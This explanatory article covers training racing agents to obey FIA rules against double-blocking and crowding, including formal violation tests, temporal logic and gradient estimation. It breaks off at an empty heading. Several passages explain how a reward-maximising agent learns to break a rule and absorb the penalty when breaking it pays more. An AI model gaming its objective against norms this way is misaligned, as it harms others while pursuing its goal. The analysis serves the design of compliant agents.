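# Training learned agents to obey rules about giving others room and not blocking them

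## Racing rules about room and blocking, and agents that learn

Norm compliance in learned agents is the problem of getting a program that has learned to pursue a goal, such as winning a race, to respect rules of conduct towards others while it does so. A norm here is a written or unwritten rule that others expect the agent to follow even when breaking it would benefit the agent. Engineers face this problem with self-driving cars, self-steering ships and robots that move through crowds. Motor racing is an unusually clear case because its governing body, the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), has written down how much room a driver must leave a rival and how often a driver may move to block one. Drivers have a great deal to win by breaking these rules, and cameras record them when they do.

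### One pass on a straight

On 7 December 2025, at the Abu Dhabi Grand Prix, Lando Norris of McLaren came up fast behind Yuki Tsunoda of Red Bull on the straight that leads to Turn 6. It was lap 23 and they were racing for third place, according to Formula 1's *2025 Abu Dhabi Grand Prix*. Tsunoda was the defender, the driver in front who wants to keep his place, and Norris was the attacker, the driver behind who wants to pass.

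A faster attacker needs only a free lane to pass. If the defender moves across to close one side of the track, the attacker steers for the other. If the defender may move only once, the faster car will usually get by, given enough straight. A second move closes the other side when the attacker is already very close and has little time to react, so the attacker must brake, leave the track or crash. Squeezing an attacker at the edge of the track forces the same choice. The attacker draws alongside, between the defender and the edge, and the defender drifts over until the gap is narrower than a car. Both tactics stop the pass while slowing the defender very little.

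Tsunoda's defence involved some of both. The stewards, who judge incidents, found that he had changed direction several times and had in effect forced Norris to leave the track to avoid a collision (FIA, 2025). They gave Tsunoda a five-second time penalty and one penalty point on his licence. Norris completed his pass off the track, which is normally an offence as well, but the stewards let it stand because he would have passed on the track without Tsunoda's extra moves (companion decision, FIA, 2025).

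The second block was a better bet for Red Bull than it looks, because the five-second penalty fell on Tsunoda's race while any benefit would have gone to Max Verstappen's championship. PlanetF1's *Yuki Tsunoda sends message to Lando Norris amid ‘very harsh’ penalty ‘review’* recounts that Red Bull had called on Tsunoda to slow Norris down to help Verstappen, his team-mate. Verstappen finished the season two points behind Norris. The plan failed because Norris drove around Tsunoda.

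### The rules as the FIA writes them

The rule on blocking is in Chapter IV, Article 2(b) of the FIA's *Appendix L to the International Sporting Code* (2026). The Code is the general rulebook of motor sport, and the FIA's *Sporting Regulations* (2026) for Formula 1 require drivers to follow its provisions on conduct. The edition of Appendix L in force dates from 23 June 2026 and is the newest in the FIA's list, *Appendix L International Sporting Code*. It accompanies the version of the FIA's *International Sporting Code* (2026) that applies from 26 June.

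Article 2(b) contains the one-motion rule: "More than one change of direction to defend a position is not permitted." Under the same article, a driver who leaves the racing line, the fastest path round the circuit, to block and then moves back towards it should leave at least one car's width between their own car and the edge of the track on the approach to the corner. The article also prohibits manoeuvres liable to hinder other drivers, such as the deliberate crowding of a car beyond the edge of the track and "any other abnormal change of direction". Researchers have turned the duties about the edge into an enough-space rule, which forbids the defender from cutting across a faster attacker who is passing near the edge of the track.

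Drivers understand all this well enough, but a programmer would need more precise rules. The article sets no minimum size for a change of direction, so a twitch of the wheel and a swerve across the whole track might both count. It also doesn't specify when the counting starts. Under the article, a driver "should" leave a car's width, whereas crowding is "strictly prohibited", but only when it is deliberate, and nobody can measure intent from the positions of two cars.

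The FIA's *Driving Standards Guidelines* (2026), whose first version for the season is dated 26 February, fill some of the gaps. They quote the two rules in the same words as the June edition of Appendix L. On a straight, a defender may be allowed to weave to break the slipstream, the pocket of disturbed air that helps a following car go faster, provided the follower is a safe distance behind. Once the defender has begun to slow for a corner, they may change direction only to follow the racing line.

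The guidelines use the cars' relative positions to define when an attacker has earned room in a corner. On the inside, the attacker's front axle must be at least level with the defender's mirror before and at the apex, the innermost point of the corner. The test is stricter on the outside, where the attacker's front axle must be ahead of the defender's at the apex. In both cases, the attacker must also be in control of the car and able to complete the corner within track limits. Once these conditions are met, the defender must avoid a collision and must not force the attacker off the track.

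Both rules have counterparts outside racing. A driver who overtakes on an ordinary road must not cut in on the vehicle just passed, and a robot on a pavement must not crowd a pedestrian against a wall.

### What the rules leave to the stewards

The stewards judge by the regulations and use the guidelines, including the axle and mirror criteria, as an aid. When the FIA (2026) released the guidelines to the public in March, it described them as "of no regulatory value". The guidelines also list other factors to weigh: whether the move was late or "optimistic", what the drivers could reasonably see or anticipate, how worn the tyres were, and whether anyone tried to avoid the collision. Under the Sporting Regulations, the stewards choose whether to investigate, and they impose no penalty unless one driver was clearly "wholly or predominantly to blame".

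Two incidents at the same circuit, a day short of a year apart, show how much this matters. In 2025 Norris had left the track on the straight before Turn 6. On 6 December 2026 he left it at Turn 6 itself, this time while defending against George Russell of Mercedes. *Lando Norris time penalty that has cost McLaren $10 million explained* (Walsh, 2026) reproduces the stewards' reasoning. Russell's front axle was ahead of Norris's mirror before and at the apex, so the overtake was legitimate. The stewards accepted that Norris went off to avoid a collision. He rejoined 1.1 seconds in front, and his team told him to stay there. He eased off over the next seven corners until the gap was 0.3 seconds, and Russell passed him on the following lap. The stewards still found a breach, because Russell had won that later pass by racing for it and Norris had never handed the place back. They reduced the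 standard penalty to five seconds because he had tried to, but McLaren still lost third place in the constructors' championship as a result of the penalty.

In both 2025 and 2026, the same driver ran off the road at the same circuit to avoid a crash and came back in front. The stewards excused him the first time and penalised him the second because the two cases differed in who had a right to that piece of track. They decided who had that right partly by asking what would have happened if one of the cars had been driven differently. Answering that question requires a model of what the drivers would have done, as well as a recording of the cars' positions.

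Stewards also use judgement in setting the size of the penalty. Under the FIA's *2026 Formula 1 Penalty Guidelines* (2026), the penalty for a second change of direction in a race ranges from five seconds to a drive-through, a compulsory trip through the pit lane that takes considerably longer. The penalty for forcing a driver off the track starts at ten seconds, but drops to five in mitigating circumstances and rises if the move was dangerous or deliberate. In The Race's *All you need to know about a big F1 penalty guidelines reveal*, Garry Connelly, who chairs the stewards, compared these ranges to the sentencing bands that judges use. Stewards sometimes go above the minimum. PlanetF1's *Isack Hadjar accepts FIA punishment after chaotic Canadian GP* describes how Hadjar, driving for Red Bull, moved across on Charles Leclerc at the Canadian Grand Prix in May 2026, and Leclerc put a wheel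 on the grass and backed out. Hadjar got ten seconds, although the copy of the stewards' document on f1.powerdata.dk lists the same offence for which Tsunoda had got five.

The FIA draws four stewards for each race from a larger pool, and one of them is a former driver. According to Formula 1's *FIA to introduce full-time stewards in F1 from 2027*, it plans to start recruiting full-time stewards in 2027 and eventually have 12 to 15. The FIA hopes this will make decisions more consistent, so a program trained on the stewards' past verdicts would learn from decisions that the FIA itself thinks could be improved.

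### How a program learns to defend, or plans to

Suppose a program drives the defending car. Many times a second, it observes its own speed and position, the distance to each edge of the track, the attacker's position and how quickly the gap is closing. It then sets the steering, throttle and brake. Its policy is the function that maps its observations to its actions. In most current work, the policy is a neural network, a large formula whose output depends on many adjustable numbers.

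Reinforcement learning sets those numbers by trial and error. The designer first chooses a reward, a number that the agent receives at each step. In racing it might be the distance covered since the last step, with a bonus for gaining a place and a deduction for losing one. The agent then drives a very large number of races, nearly always in a simulator, and the training procedure keeps adjusting the policy so that actions which led to high totals become more likely. The quantity that training tries to make large is the sum of the rewards over the whole run,

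R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T,

where r₁ is the reward at the first step and r_T the reward at the last. (Many versions count later rewards for a little less than earlier ones.)

In an invented example, an agent earns one point for every second it stays in front, and twenty seconds of the race remain. If it moves once and then holds its line, as the one-motion rule requires, the attacker passes after five seconds and the agent earns 5 points. If it moves twice, it stays in front to the finish and earns 20. The sum has no term for blocking, so training will favour the second move just as it favours a better line through a corner. The designer can subtract points for each violation, but a deduction of five still leaves 15 for the double block against 5 for fair driving, so the agent will learn to block and take the penalty. Tsunoda's five-second penalty has the same weakness, because a driver can gain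 more by blocking than the penalty takes away.

A planner instead computes its actions during the race from a model of the world, which here means equations for how the two cars move and a prediction of what the attacker will do. It plans a sequence of actions for the next few seconds, carries out the first, checks where the cars now are and plans again. It compares plans using an objective, a single number such as the predicted lead over the attacker at the end of the sequence. It may also have constraints, which a plan must meet whatever its score, such as staying between the white lines and not colliding with the other car. A penalty in the objective is less strict, because enough extra progress can outweigh it.

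Many planners improve a plan by following a gradient. For each action in the plan, the gradient gives the rate at which the objective would change if that action changed slightly. Turning the wheel a fraction further left in the second second of the plan might, for instance, add ten centimetres to the predicted lead. The planner shifts all the actions a little in the direction that raises the objective, recalculates, and repeats this until no small shift helps. (Some planners search through a finite set of possible plans instead, and can do without a gradient.)

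The same rule causes different problems for the two kinds of program. The one-motion rule is difficult for a planner that follows gradients because the number of moves is always a whole number. Steering slightly less during an illegal second move nearly always leaves the count at 2, so the gradient of the count is zero and doesn't show how to change the steering to make it legal. The enough-space rule is easier in one respect, since the gap between a car and the edge of the track changes smoothly with the steering. But the duty to leave that gap begins only when the attacker has a claim to it, and if that claim depends on an axle drawing level with a mirror, it begins abruptly.

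An agent that learns by trial and error can use a verdict of that kind. Most such training does use gradients, but they describe how the policy's adjustable numbers affect the average total reward, and the training procedure estimates them from the races the agent has driven. The verdict is only a number added to the total, so it need not change smoothly with anything. However, the agent has to break the rule and keep it many times before the difference shows up in its totals, and a single penalty at the end of a straight doesn't reveal which of several hundred steering inputs caused it.

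### Why racing makes a good test

A racing driver who keeps to one defensive move, as the rules require, can lose a place by doing so, and the results show the loss. An agent's compliance is therefore more informative here than with the many rules of good conduct that it may have little reason to break. The results will also show lost positions if a remedy makes an agent polite by making it slow. Reinforcement learning has already produced agents fast enough for this to matter, including Gran Turismo Sophy, which Sony AI trained to race in a video game.

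Racing violations can also be counted. In the 2025 Abu Dhabi race alone, the stewards penalised Tsunoda, Lance Stroll and Oliver Bearman for changing direction more than once. One FIA (2025) document records Stroll's moves on the straight before Turn 9. Another FIA (2025) document records that Bearman did the same there six minutes later, while holding up Stroll. Each of the three drivers received a five-second penalty and one penalty point.

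The stewards investigated and punished three breaches, but more may well have occurred. A simulator stores the position of every car at every instant, so a researcher can check whole races for violations and compare the total with the places won and lost. This requires a version of the rule precise enough for a computer to apply without a steward.

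## Writing the rule as a test a computer can run

A violation test is a function that takes a recording of behaviour and returns 1 if someone broke the rule and 0 otherwise. To write one, a designer chooses quantities that a simulator or sensor can record, sets thresholds for vague words such as "close" and "move", and combines them into a definition of a violation. The designer then checks the definition against awkward cases, including fair driving that it might wrongly count as a violation and real violations that it might miss. Two published sets of racing definitions give wrong results in some of these cases, so an agent trained on either set would learn partly from those errors.

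Tests usually record positions and speeds, because using them requires no guess about what a driver meant. In the drone races of *Strategizing at Speed* (2026), an automated referee uses only the drones' positions and velocities, not their strategies. It also decides which drone is currently the attacker and tells all the competitors. A test needs that information whenever a rule binds only one side. According to Prignoli's *Predictive Motion Planning and Control for Autonomous Racing Under Regulations* (2026), the Indy Autonomous Challenge, a competition for full-size driverless race cars, assigned the roles for each round of its 2024 passing contest, so they did not have to be worked out during the race.

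### A larger gap for the car behind

Thakkar, Samyal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Control for Head-to-Head Autonomous Racing*, wrote two rules for simulated kart races between two players, i and j. One of them is about distance and asks more of the kart behind:

dist(i, j) ≥ s₁ if player i is behind player j,

dist(i, j) ≥ s₀ otherwise.

Here dist(i, j) is the distance from the nose of i's kart to j's kart at a given time step, s₁ is the larger safety margin and s₀ is the smaller one. The same condition, with i and j swapped, applies to the other player. Suppose s₁ is 5 metres and s₀ is 1 metre (invented values), and one kart is following 3 metres behind the other. Only the follower is in breach. The rule is meant to let the leader choose a line without having to allow for an aggressive follower hitting it from behind.

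The formula doesn't define "behind", and the definition determines whether anyone can overtake without breaking the rule. If it means only "less far along the track", an attacker passing 2 metres to one side is still behind until the karts are level. With s₁ at 5 metres, every such pass would break the rule. The paper's list of symbols uses "directly behind", which is better because an attacker who has pulled out to one side then needs only the smaller margin.

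A harder case is the cut-in, where the leader swerves into the follower's lane and ends up 3 metres ahead. The follower is now directly behind with too small a gap, so the test returns 1 against the follower, which only drove straight on. The test needs a record of what happened just before, because the two positions at one instant don't show which vehicle closed the gap.

### Counting lane changes

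The other rule limits swerving on straights. Thakkar and colleagues divide the track into numbered lanes and allow a player at most L lane changes on any one straight. They keep a count l for each player, which they update at every time step t:

l(t) = l(t − 1) + 1 if the player is still on the same type of section, straight or curve, and z(t) ≠ z(t − 1),

l(t) = 0 otherwise.

Here z(t) is the player's lane number at time t. On a straight, l(t) must not exceed L, but there is no limit on a curve.

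The prose describes a total for the whole straight, but the formula resets the count to zero at any step without a lane change, because that step falls under "otherwise". Suppose L is 1 and a player occupies lanes 1, 2, 2, 3 at four successive steps on one straight. The counts are 0, 1, 0, 1, so the player never exceeds the limit despite changing lanes twice. Changes add up only if they happen at consecutive steps. The simulation runs at 50 steps a second, so to exceed this limit a driver would have to cross two lane boundaries within a twenty-fifth of a second. A kart running along a boundary might do so if its lane number flickers between 1 and 2, but a kart weaving across the track would not.

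The repair is one extra line:

l(t) = l(t − 1) if the player is still on the same type of section and z(t) = z(t − 1).

The count now returns to zero only when the player enters a new section. If the player's lanes are 1, 2, 2, 3, the counts are 0, 1, 1, 2, and the fourth step breaks the limit. *Hierarchical Control for Cooperative Teams in Competitive Autonomous Racing* (Thakkar, Samyal and colleagues, 2024), the journal version for team races, repeats the original formula, including its reset. The experiments compare controllers partly by their illegal lane changes, and the meaning of those numbers depends on whether the software kept the total described in the prose. Anyone reproducing the experiments should check the counter in the published code before copying the formula.

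The repaired counter still gives some wrong answers. A single sweep from lane 1 to lane 3 passes through lane 2, so it counts as two moves. A defender who blocks once and then returns towards the racing line also changes lanes twice, although the FIA permits the return if the driver leaves a car's width at the edge. Raising L to 2 would allow both manoeuvres, but it would also allow a real second block. The formula doesn't include the attacker, so lane changes on an empty straight count the same as lane changes made to defend a position.

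### Blocking as overlap

Huang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Play in the Fast Lane*, bring the attacker into the definition. For the defender D and the attacker A, they record three quantities at each time step τ: the distance d travelled along the track, the sideways distance e from the centreline (positive on one side and negative on the other), and the speed v. They then define

Block(τ) = 1 if dᴰ > dᴬ and |eᴰ − eᴬ| ≤ W, and 0 otherwise,

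where W is the width of a car. Two cars of equal width overlap sideways when their centres are less than one width apart. Block is therefore 1 when the defender is ahead and at least partly in the attacker's way.

The one-motion rule looks for a pattern in Block over time. The defender breaks it if there are four time steps τ₁ < τ₂ < τ₃ < τ₄, not necessarily consecutive, such that

Block(τ₁) = 0, Block(τ₂) = 1, Block(τ₃) = 0, Block(τ₄) = 1.

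The attacker's way is open, then closed, then open, then closed again. In other words, Block switches from 0 to 1 at least twice.

The enough-space rule needs only two time steps, τ₁ < τ₂. The defender breaks it if all of these hold:

Block(τ₁) = 0,

vᴬ − vᴰ > Δv at τ₁,

W_track/2 − |eᴬ| ≤ W at τ₁,

Block(τ₂) = 1.

The test checks whether the defender gets in the way after the attacker has a clear way past, is faster than the defender by more than a threshold Δv, and is within one car's width of the track's edge. In the experiments, Δv is 1.5 metres per second. The cars are 1.8 metres wide and the track is 5.8 metres wide, so the attacker is close enough to the edge if its centre is at least 1.1 metres from the centreline.

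Both rules catch the standard offences. The weakness is that Block depends on the relative position of two cars, so either driver can change it. Suppose the defender drives straight on at +1.0 metres while the attacker moves from −1.0 to +0.5 metres, back to −1.0, and to +0.5 again. The sideways distance between the cars is 2.0, 0.5, 2.0 and 0.5 metres, so Block takes the values 0, 1, 0, 1 and the test returns 1 against the defender. An attacker could therefore get a rival penalised just by weaving behind it.

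Suppose the attacker drives straight ahead at +0.7 metres while the defender weaves between 0 and +1.5 metres. The sideways distance between them is 0.7 metres at one end of the weave and 0.8 at the other. Block never switches from 1, so the test returns 0 however long the defender weaves.

Block also has no limit on how far ahead the defender may be, so a car 200 metres ahead can count as blocking. The one-motion rule also doesn't limit the time between τ₁ and τ₄. Over a whole race, one legal block on each of two straights would produce 0, 1, 0, 1, which the test would count as a violation. This rarely matters for Huang and colleagues, who apply the test to plans of only six seconds, but counting violations in full races would require splitting the recording into straights first.

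### A repaired one-motion rule

A better test would measure the defender's own movements from a reference, and only when an attacker is near. The defender's racing line could be that reference, since a computer can easily measure how far a car is from it. The Indy Autonomous Challenge already uses the racing line this way. According to Prignoli, its rules prohibit the defender from deviating reactively from its racing line to obstruct the attacker. That is stricter than the FIA's rule, which allows one block, and applying the word "reactively" still requires knowing why the driver moved.

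Let u be the defender's distance from the racing line, on either side. Let m be the smallest shift that counts as a move, and g the largest gap at which the attacker is close enough for blocking to matter. The repaired test returns 1 if there are four time steps τ₁ < τ₂ < τ₃ < τ₄ on a single straight such that

u(τ₂) − u(τ₁) ≥ m,

u(τ₂) − u(τ₃) ≥ m,

u(τ₄) − u(τ₃) ≥ m,

and the attacker is behind the defender by no more than g from τ₁ to τ₄. In words, the defender moves off the racing line, comes back and moves off again, all with an attacker close behind.

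The table shows both tests applied to five cases. The racing line runs along the centreline, m is 0.9 metres (half a car's width) and g is 20 metres. The attacker is 10 metres behind except in the last row. Positions are in metres from the centreline at four successive moments, except in the third row, where three are enough.

| Case | Defender | Attacker | Block | Test by Huang and colleagues | Repaired test |
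|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker weaves, defender drives straight | +1.0, +1.0, +1.0, +1.0 | −1.0, +0.5, −1.0, +0.5 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Defender weaves, attacker drives straight | 0, +1.5, 0, +1.5 | +0.7, +0.7, +0.7, +0.7 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One block, then back to the line | 0, +1.5, 0 | +1.9, +1.9, +1.9 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A block on each side | 0, −1.0, 0, +1.0 | −1.9, −1.9, +1.9, +1.9 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
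| The same movements, 60 metres apart | 0, −1.0, 0, +1.0 | −1.9, −1.9, +1.9, +1.9 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The repaired test gives the right answer in all five cases. The last row fits the FIA's tolerance of weaving when the car behind is at a safe distance.

This rule allows a defender any number of 0.8-metre moves, and an agent rewarded for staying in front may well learn to use them. It also counts swerving twice to avoid debris as a violation. Positions must be recorded often enough to capture the moment when the defender crosses the racing line. Huang and colleagues plan in steps of 0.4 seconds, and a car could cross from one side to the other within a single step without appearing near the line in the data.

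A defender returning to the racing line can also shut the attacker out as effectively as a second block. That doesn't happen in the third row, because a defender in the middle of a 5.8-metre track leaves 2.0 metres on each side, just enough for a car 1.8 metres wide. Where the racing line runs close to the edge, as it often does before a corner, the same return would close the gap, and the designer would need a separate check on how much room the defender leaves.

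### Remembering where the cars were

The enough-space rule has a similar flaw. Suppose a defender drives straight on at −1.0 metres. An attacker approaches at +1.2 metres, travelling 2 metres per second faster, and then steers to +0.5 metres. At τ₁ the way was clear, and the attacker was fast enough and near the edge. At τ₂ the cars overlap by 0.3 metres. The test returns 1 against the defender, although the attacker gave up the space by steering towards it.

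Small differences in the thresholds matter too. In these simulations, each driver aims for a position 1 metre to the left or right of the centreline. A car exactly there is 1.9 metres from the nearer edge, 10 centimetres over the 1.8-metre limit, so the rule doesn't protect it while it stays there.

In *Regulation-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Autonomous Racing*, by Prignoli, Borrelli and colleagues (2025), the attacker gains the right of way by coming within two car lengths of the defender, measured along the track, while at least half a car's width to one side. The defender must then leave one and a half car widths on that side, or whatever space was available when the attacker gained the right of way, if that was less. To apply this, the program uses a method engineers call sample-and-hold. It stores both cars' positions when the gap falls to two car lengths, keeps them for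 as long as the attacker stays within that range or moves ahead, and resumes updating them if the attacker drops back.

The stored positions handle the case where the attacker changes course. Suppose a car's centre can come no closer than 0.9 metres to the edge, so +2.0 metres is the furthest it can go on the attacker's side. When the gap closes, the defender is at −1.0 metres and has 3.0 metres of room on that side. The rule requires it to leave one and a half car widths, or 2.7 metres, so it must not move beyond −0.7 metres. If the defender drives straight on, it complies whatever the attacker does next. If it drifts across to +0.5 metres, it leaves only 1.5 metres and breaks the rule.

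In the formulas, the program checks the attacker's sideways position only at the stored moment, when the gap closes to two car lengths. An attacker that follows directly behind to within that distance, using the slipstream, and only then pulls out gains no right of way until it drops back and tries again. The prose version of the rule would allow it to qualify later, which seems closer to how people race.

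Prignoli and colleagues make the attacker alone responsible for avoiding a collision. This is the same unequal treatment as in the kart rules, and they give a reason for it. If the defender also had to avoid contact, an attacker could drive at it and force it off the racing line. (The attacker in their planner knows that the defender must yield and uses this to pass more often.)

### The same rules in temporal logic

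All of these tests describe an order of events, and there is a standard notation for that. Temporal logic adds words about time to the ordinary logic of "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). Signal temporal logic is the version for measured quantities such as speed and position. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RESTL*, set out its three main operators, where φ and ψ stand for any statements that are true or false at a given moment:

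- G[a,b] φ, "always": φ is true at every moment from a to b time units from now.
- F[a,b] φ, "eventually": φ is true at one or more moments in that period.
- φ U[a,b] ψ, "until": ψ becomes true at some moment in that period, and φ is true from now until then.

One of their examples is a requirement for a vehicle's transmission:

G[0,21](velocity > 40 → F[1,4](RPM < 2500)).

Whenever the velocity exceeds 40 during the next 21 time units, the engine speed must be below 2500 at some moment between one and four units later. An operator without time bounds in brackets covers the whole recording.

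The one-motion violation that Huang and colleagues define translates directly. If B means that Block is 1, then the defender breaks the rule when

F(¬B ∧ F(B ∧ F(¬B ∧ F B)))

is true. Eventually the way is open, after which it is eventually closed, then open, then closed. The translation is exact, so it is wrong about the weaving attacker in just the same way. Logic makes a definition unambiguous, but it can't tell the designer whether Block was a good thing to measure.

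"Until" suits the right-of-way rule:

G(right of way gained → (space left U attacker clear)).

Whenever the attacker gains the right of way, the defender must leave the space until the attacker is clear, either by getting past or by dropping back. As defined above, "until" requires the attacker to get clear at some point, so if the recording ends with the cars side by side, the formula is false even though the defender left room throughout. A weaker form of "until" drops that requirement, which makes the formula true in this case.

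General-purpose tools can work with rules in this form. In *Hierarchical game-theoretic control for multi-agent autonomous racing*, Thakkar (2022) wrote racing rules in temporal logic and used a model checker, a program that examines a system's possible states, to find a strategy that satisfies them. The same formulas can produce a score, called robustness, for how narrowly a driver kept or broke a rule.

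Road rules have received more of this treatment than racing rules. The works that *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys include temporal-logic versions of the rules for motorways and for intersections. One motorway rule deals with the cut-in that defeats the kart distance rule. It comes from section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations and Article 13(5) of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. A different team, Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, write it in essentially this form:

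G(same lane ∧ other car in front ∧ ¬O(cut-in ∧ P(¬cut-in)) → safe distance).

P means "at the previous step", so "cut-in ∧ P(¬cut-in)" is true only at the moment a cut-in begins. O means "at some moment within the last t_c seconds", where t_c is a fixed allowance. The formula requires a driver to keep a safe distance from the car in front at all times, unless that car began to cut in less than t_c seconds ago. If the allowance is three seconds, a driver has three seconds to rebuild the gap after another car cuts in, and breaks the rule only if the gap is still too small after that. A kart rule with the same exception would no longer count a violation against the follower as soon as the leader swerves in front of it.

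Much of the work is in specifying exceptions. Another of the team's rules forbids driving faster than the traffic in any lane to the left, unless that traffic is in a queue, in congestion or moving slowly and the driver is only slightly faster. The test needs numbers for "slowly" and "slightly". The team also dropped some exceptions from an earlier formalisation because their motorway data contained no ramps or broad lane markings. This is reasonable for an experiment on those data, but the simplified test could give the wrong result on a road with those features.

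Rules can also conflict, and separate tests don't establish which one takes priority. The team therefore ranks its three rules, with safe distance first, then a rule about no-overtaking signs, then the rule about traffic on the left. A car may break a lower rule if that is the only way to keep a higher one.

### Translating rule text with language models

Experts write these formulas slowly and make mistakes, so researchers have tried using language models instead. The survey's references include TR2MTL, a 2024 system that uses a language model to turn traffic rules into temporal logic. Fang and colleagues, who work on requirements for machines and control systems, show what goes wrong when a model (in their case LLaMA 3-8B, a small model from Meta) learns only from pairs of sentences and formulas.

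In one example, a signal had to remain below 0.3 for a certain period. The model wrote F where it needed G, so a single dip below 0.3 would have satisfied the formula. In another, a car had to brake if its rear radar detected an obstacle and it was in reverse gear, but the model left out the reverse-gear condition. In a third, a temperature had to rise above 30°C at some point between the second and fourth hours, and the model also required it to stay above 30°C for that entire period. Fang and colleagues class this as redundancy, but it also changes the requirement.

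Errors like these would be serious in a racing rule. If F replaces G in "leave a car's width", a defender can satisfy the rule by leaving the width for an instant and then closing the gap. Yet the two formulas differ by only one letter, so a score based on text overlap would barely drop. Fang and colleagues combine text overlap with three other training signals: whether the formula contains the right conditions, whether its length is about right, and whether it still matches the original sentence when a model translates it back into English. Their system, RESTL, beat earlier methods on two datasets, according to both automatic measures and human evaluators.

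LLaMA 3-8B is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so its errors are more useful for deciding what to check than for estimating how often a current model would make mistakes. The main difficulty remains even with a better model, which would still have to invent the thresholds that the FIA's one-motion rule leaves out when translating it into logic. The resulting formula could look correct even if it were wrong. The designer can check it by running it on cases with known answers, starting with an attacker who weaves behind a defender driving in a straight line.

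## Why a yes-or-no test is hard to optimise against

Huang and colleagues call their racing rules "inherently non-differentiable", and Thakkar and colleagues write that theirs "cannot be easily differentiated". Both are right, but these descriptions cover four problems with different remedies. First, a small change in steering rarely changes the verdict. Second, the verdict depends on what happened earlier. Third, some norms cannot be captured by any reward based only on the current moment. Fourth, the verdict is about blame, so it depends partly on what the other driver did. A designer who smooths a rule to fix the first problem may still face the others.

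### Flatness

The gradient of the verdict is zero for almost every plan and undefined at the boundary between legal and illegal plans, where the verdict jumps. A planner that follows gradients therefore can't use the verdict to improve a plan.

Trial-and-error learning can do without that gradient, for a reason that takes a few lines of algebra. Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable numbers, τ for one complete race, R(τ) for the total reward in that race, including penalties, and p_θ(τ) for the probability of that race under the policy. The average total reward is

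J(θ) = Σ p_θ(τ) R(τ),

where the sum runs over all possible races. Only p_θ depends on θ. Since the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p,

∇J(θ) = Σ ∇p_θ(τ) R(τ) = Σ p_θ(τ) R(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ).

The probability of a race is a product. Some factors are the probabilities of the policy's own actions, and the rest describe how the cars respond and what the rival does. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the factors that don't contain θ drop out of the gradient. That leaves the policy-gradient identity, also known as the score-function identity:

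∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ],

where E means the average over races and π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy takes action a_t in state s_t. Nothing in the formula differentiates R, so R can contain a yes-or-no verdict. The training procedure runs some races, computes the expression in brackets for each, and averages. In this basic form, the same R multiplies the term for every action, whether or not that action mattered, and only a large number of races averages this out.

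Suppose a policy draws the size x of a sideways move from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the move breaks a rule if x is greater than a limit c. With a penalty of 1 per violation, the expected penalty is the probability of exceeding the limit, Φ((μ − c)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is a smooth function of μ, although each verdict is 0 or 1. Its slope is φ((μ − c)/σ)/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. For each try, the score-function identity gives an estimate of that slope, which is (x − μ)/σ² if the move broke the rule and zero if it didn't.

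In the table, c is 0.9 metres and σ is 0.1 metres. The last column gives the number of tries needed for the typical error of the averaged estimate to shrink to the size of the slope. With fewer tries, the estimate is mostly noise.

| Mean move | Standard deviations below the limit | Expected violations in 1,000 tries | Tries until error equals slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m | 0 | 500 | 2 |
| 0.8 m | 1 | 159 | 6 |
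| 0.7 m | 2 | 23 | 44 |
| 0.6 m | 3 | 1.3 | 745 |
| 0.5 m | 4 | 0.03 | 31,700 |

At a mean of 0.5 metres, about 97% of batches of 1,000 tries contain no violation, so their estimated slope is exactly zero. If larger moves win more races, training will push the mean upwards, and the agent will learn nothing about the limit until it starts to cross it.

The problem is worse in the opposite case, where the agent has already learned to win by making moves of 1.3 metres. It makes only about 3 legal moves in 100,000 tries, so it has almost no chance to discover that a smaller move would avoid the penalty. The basic estimate would need about 56 million tries, because nearly every try adds a large random term. Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the penalty can reduce this noise without changing the average estimate. With a baseline of 1, the number of tries needed falls back to 31,700.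 A larger σ also helps because the agent tries a wider range of moves, but it makes the agent drive less precisely during training.

Adding random variation doesn't by itself help a planner that follows gradients. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) analyse the same kind of threshold in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*. If the planner adds noise to its action many times and averages the gradients of the verdicts, it gets zero, even though the true slope of the expected penalty isn't zero. This wrong estimate also looks perfectly reliable, because every sample gives the same zero. The score-function estimate, which uses the verdicts without their gradients, is correct on average.

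This misleads methods that combine the two estimates and give more weight to the one that varies less. Because a list of zeros doesn't vary, it gets all the weight. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) propose a check that can detect this problem in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* If a function is smooth, large differences in its value should come with differences in its gradient, or at least with a large average gradient. When the values vary too much for the gradients to explain, their method falls back on the score-function estimate.

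In the example above, the check works when the mean is at the limit, because half the verdicts are 1 and every gradient is zero. When the mean is four standard deviations from the limit, the check usually detects nothing, because a typical batch has no violations and so the verdicts don't vary either. In simulated walking and hopping tasks, Onoda and colleagues found that noisy gradients were a bigger obstacle than wrong ones, even after they made the ground contacts much stiffer. That result doesn't apply to violation tests, because those contacts are steep but still have informative gradients.

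In a full race, the rest of the reward fluctuates too, which makes the penalty even harder to detect. Liu and Feng call the general problem the "curse of rarity" (*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, 2024). Their 2022 preprint considers training in which only rare events, a fraction ρ of the data, affect the average gradient, while everything else adds noise that averages to zero. If the individual gradient terms are about as large in ordinary events as in rare ones, keeping the ordinary terms multiplies the variance of the estimate by at least 1/ρ, or a million for events that make up one in a million samples. Liu and Feng add that the agent needs near misses as well as crashes to learn what avoiding a crash looks like. For the one-motion rule, a near miss might be a defender who starts a second move and abandons it.

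A designer can easily check whether a yes-or-no test is flat, meaning that small changes in behaviour don't change its verdict. For a planner, the designer changes each action in a plan slightly and reruns the test to see whether any verdict changes. For a learning agent, the designer counts the passes and violations in each training batch, because a batch with all violations or none contains almost no information about where the limit lies.

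### Memory

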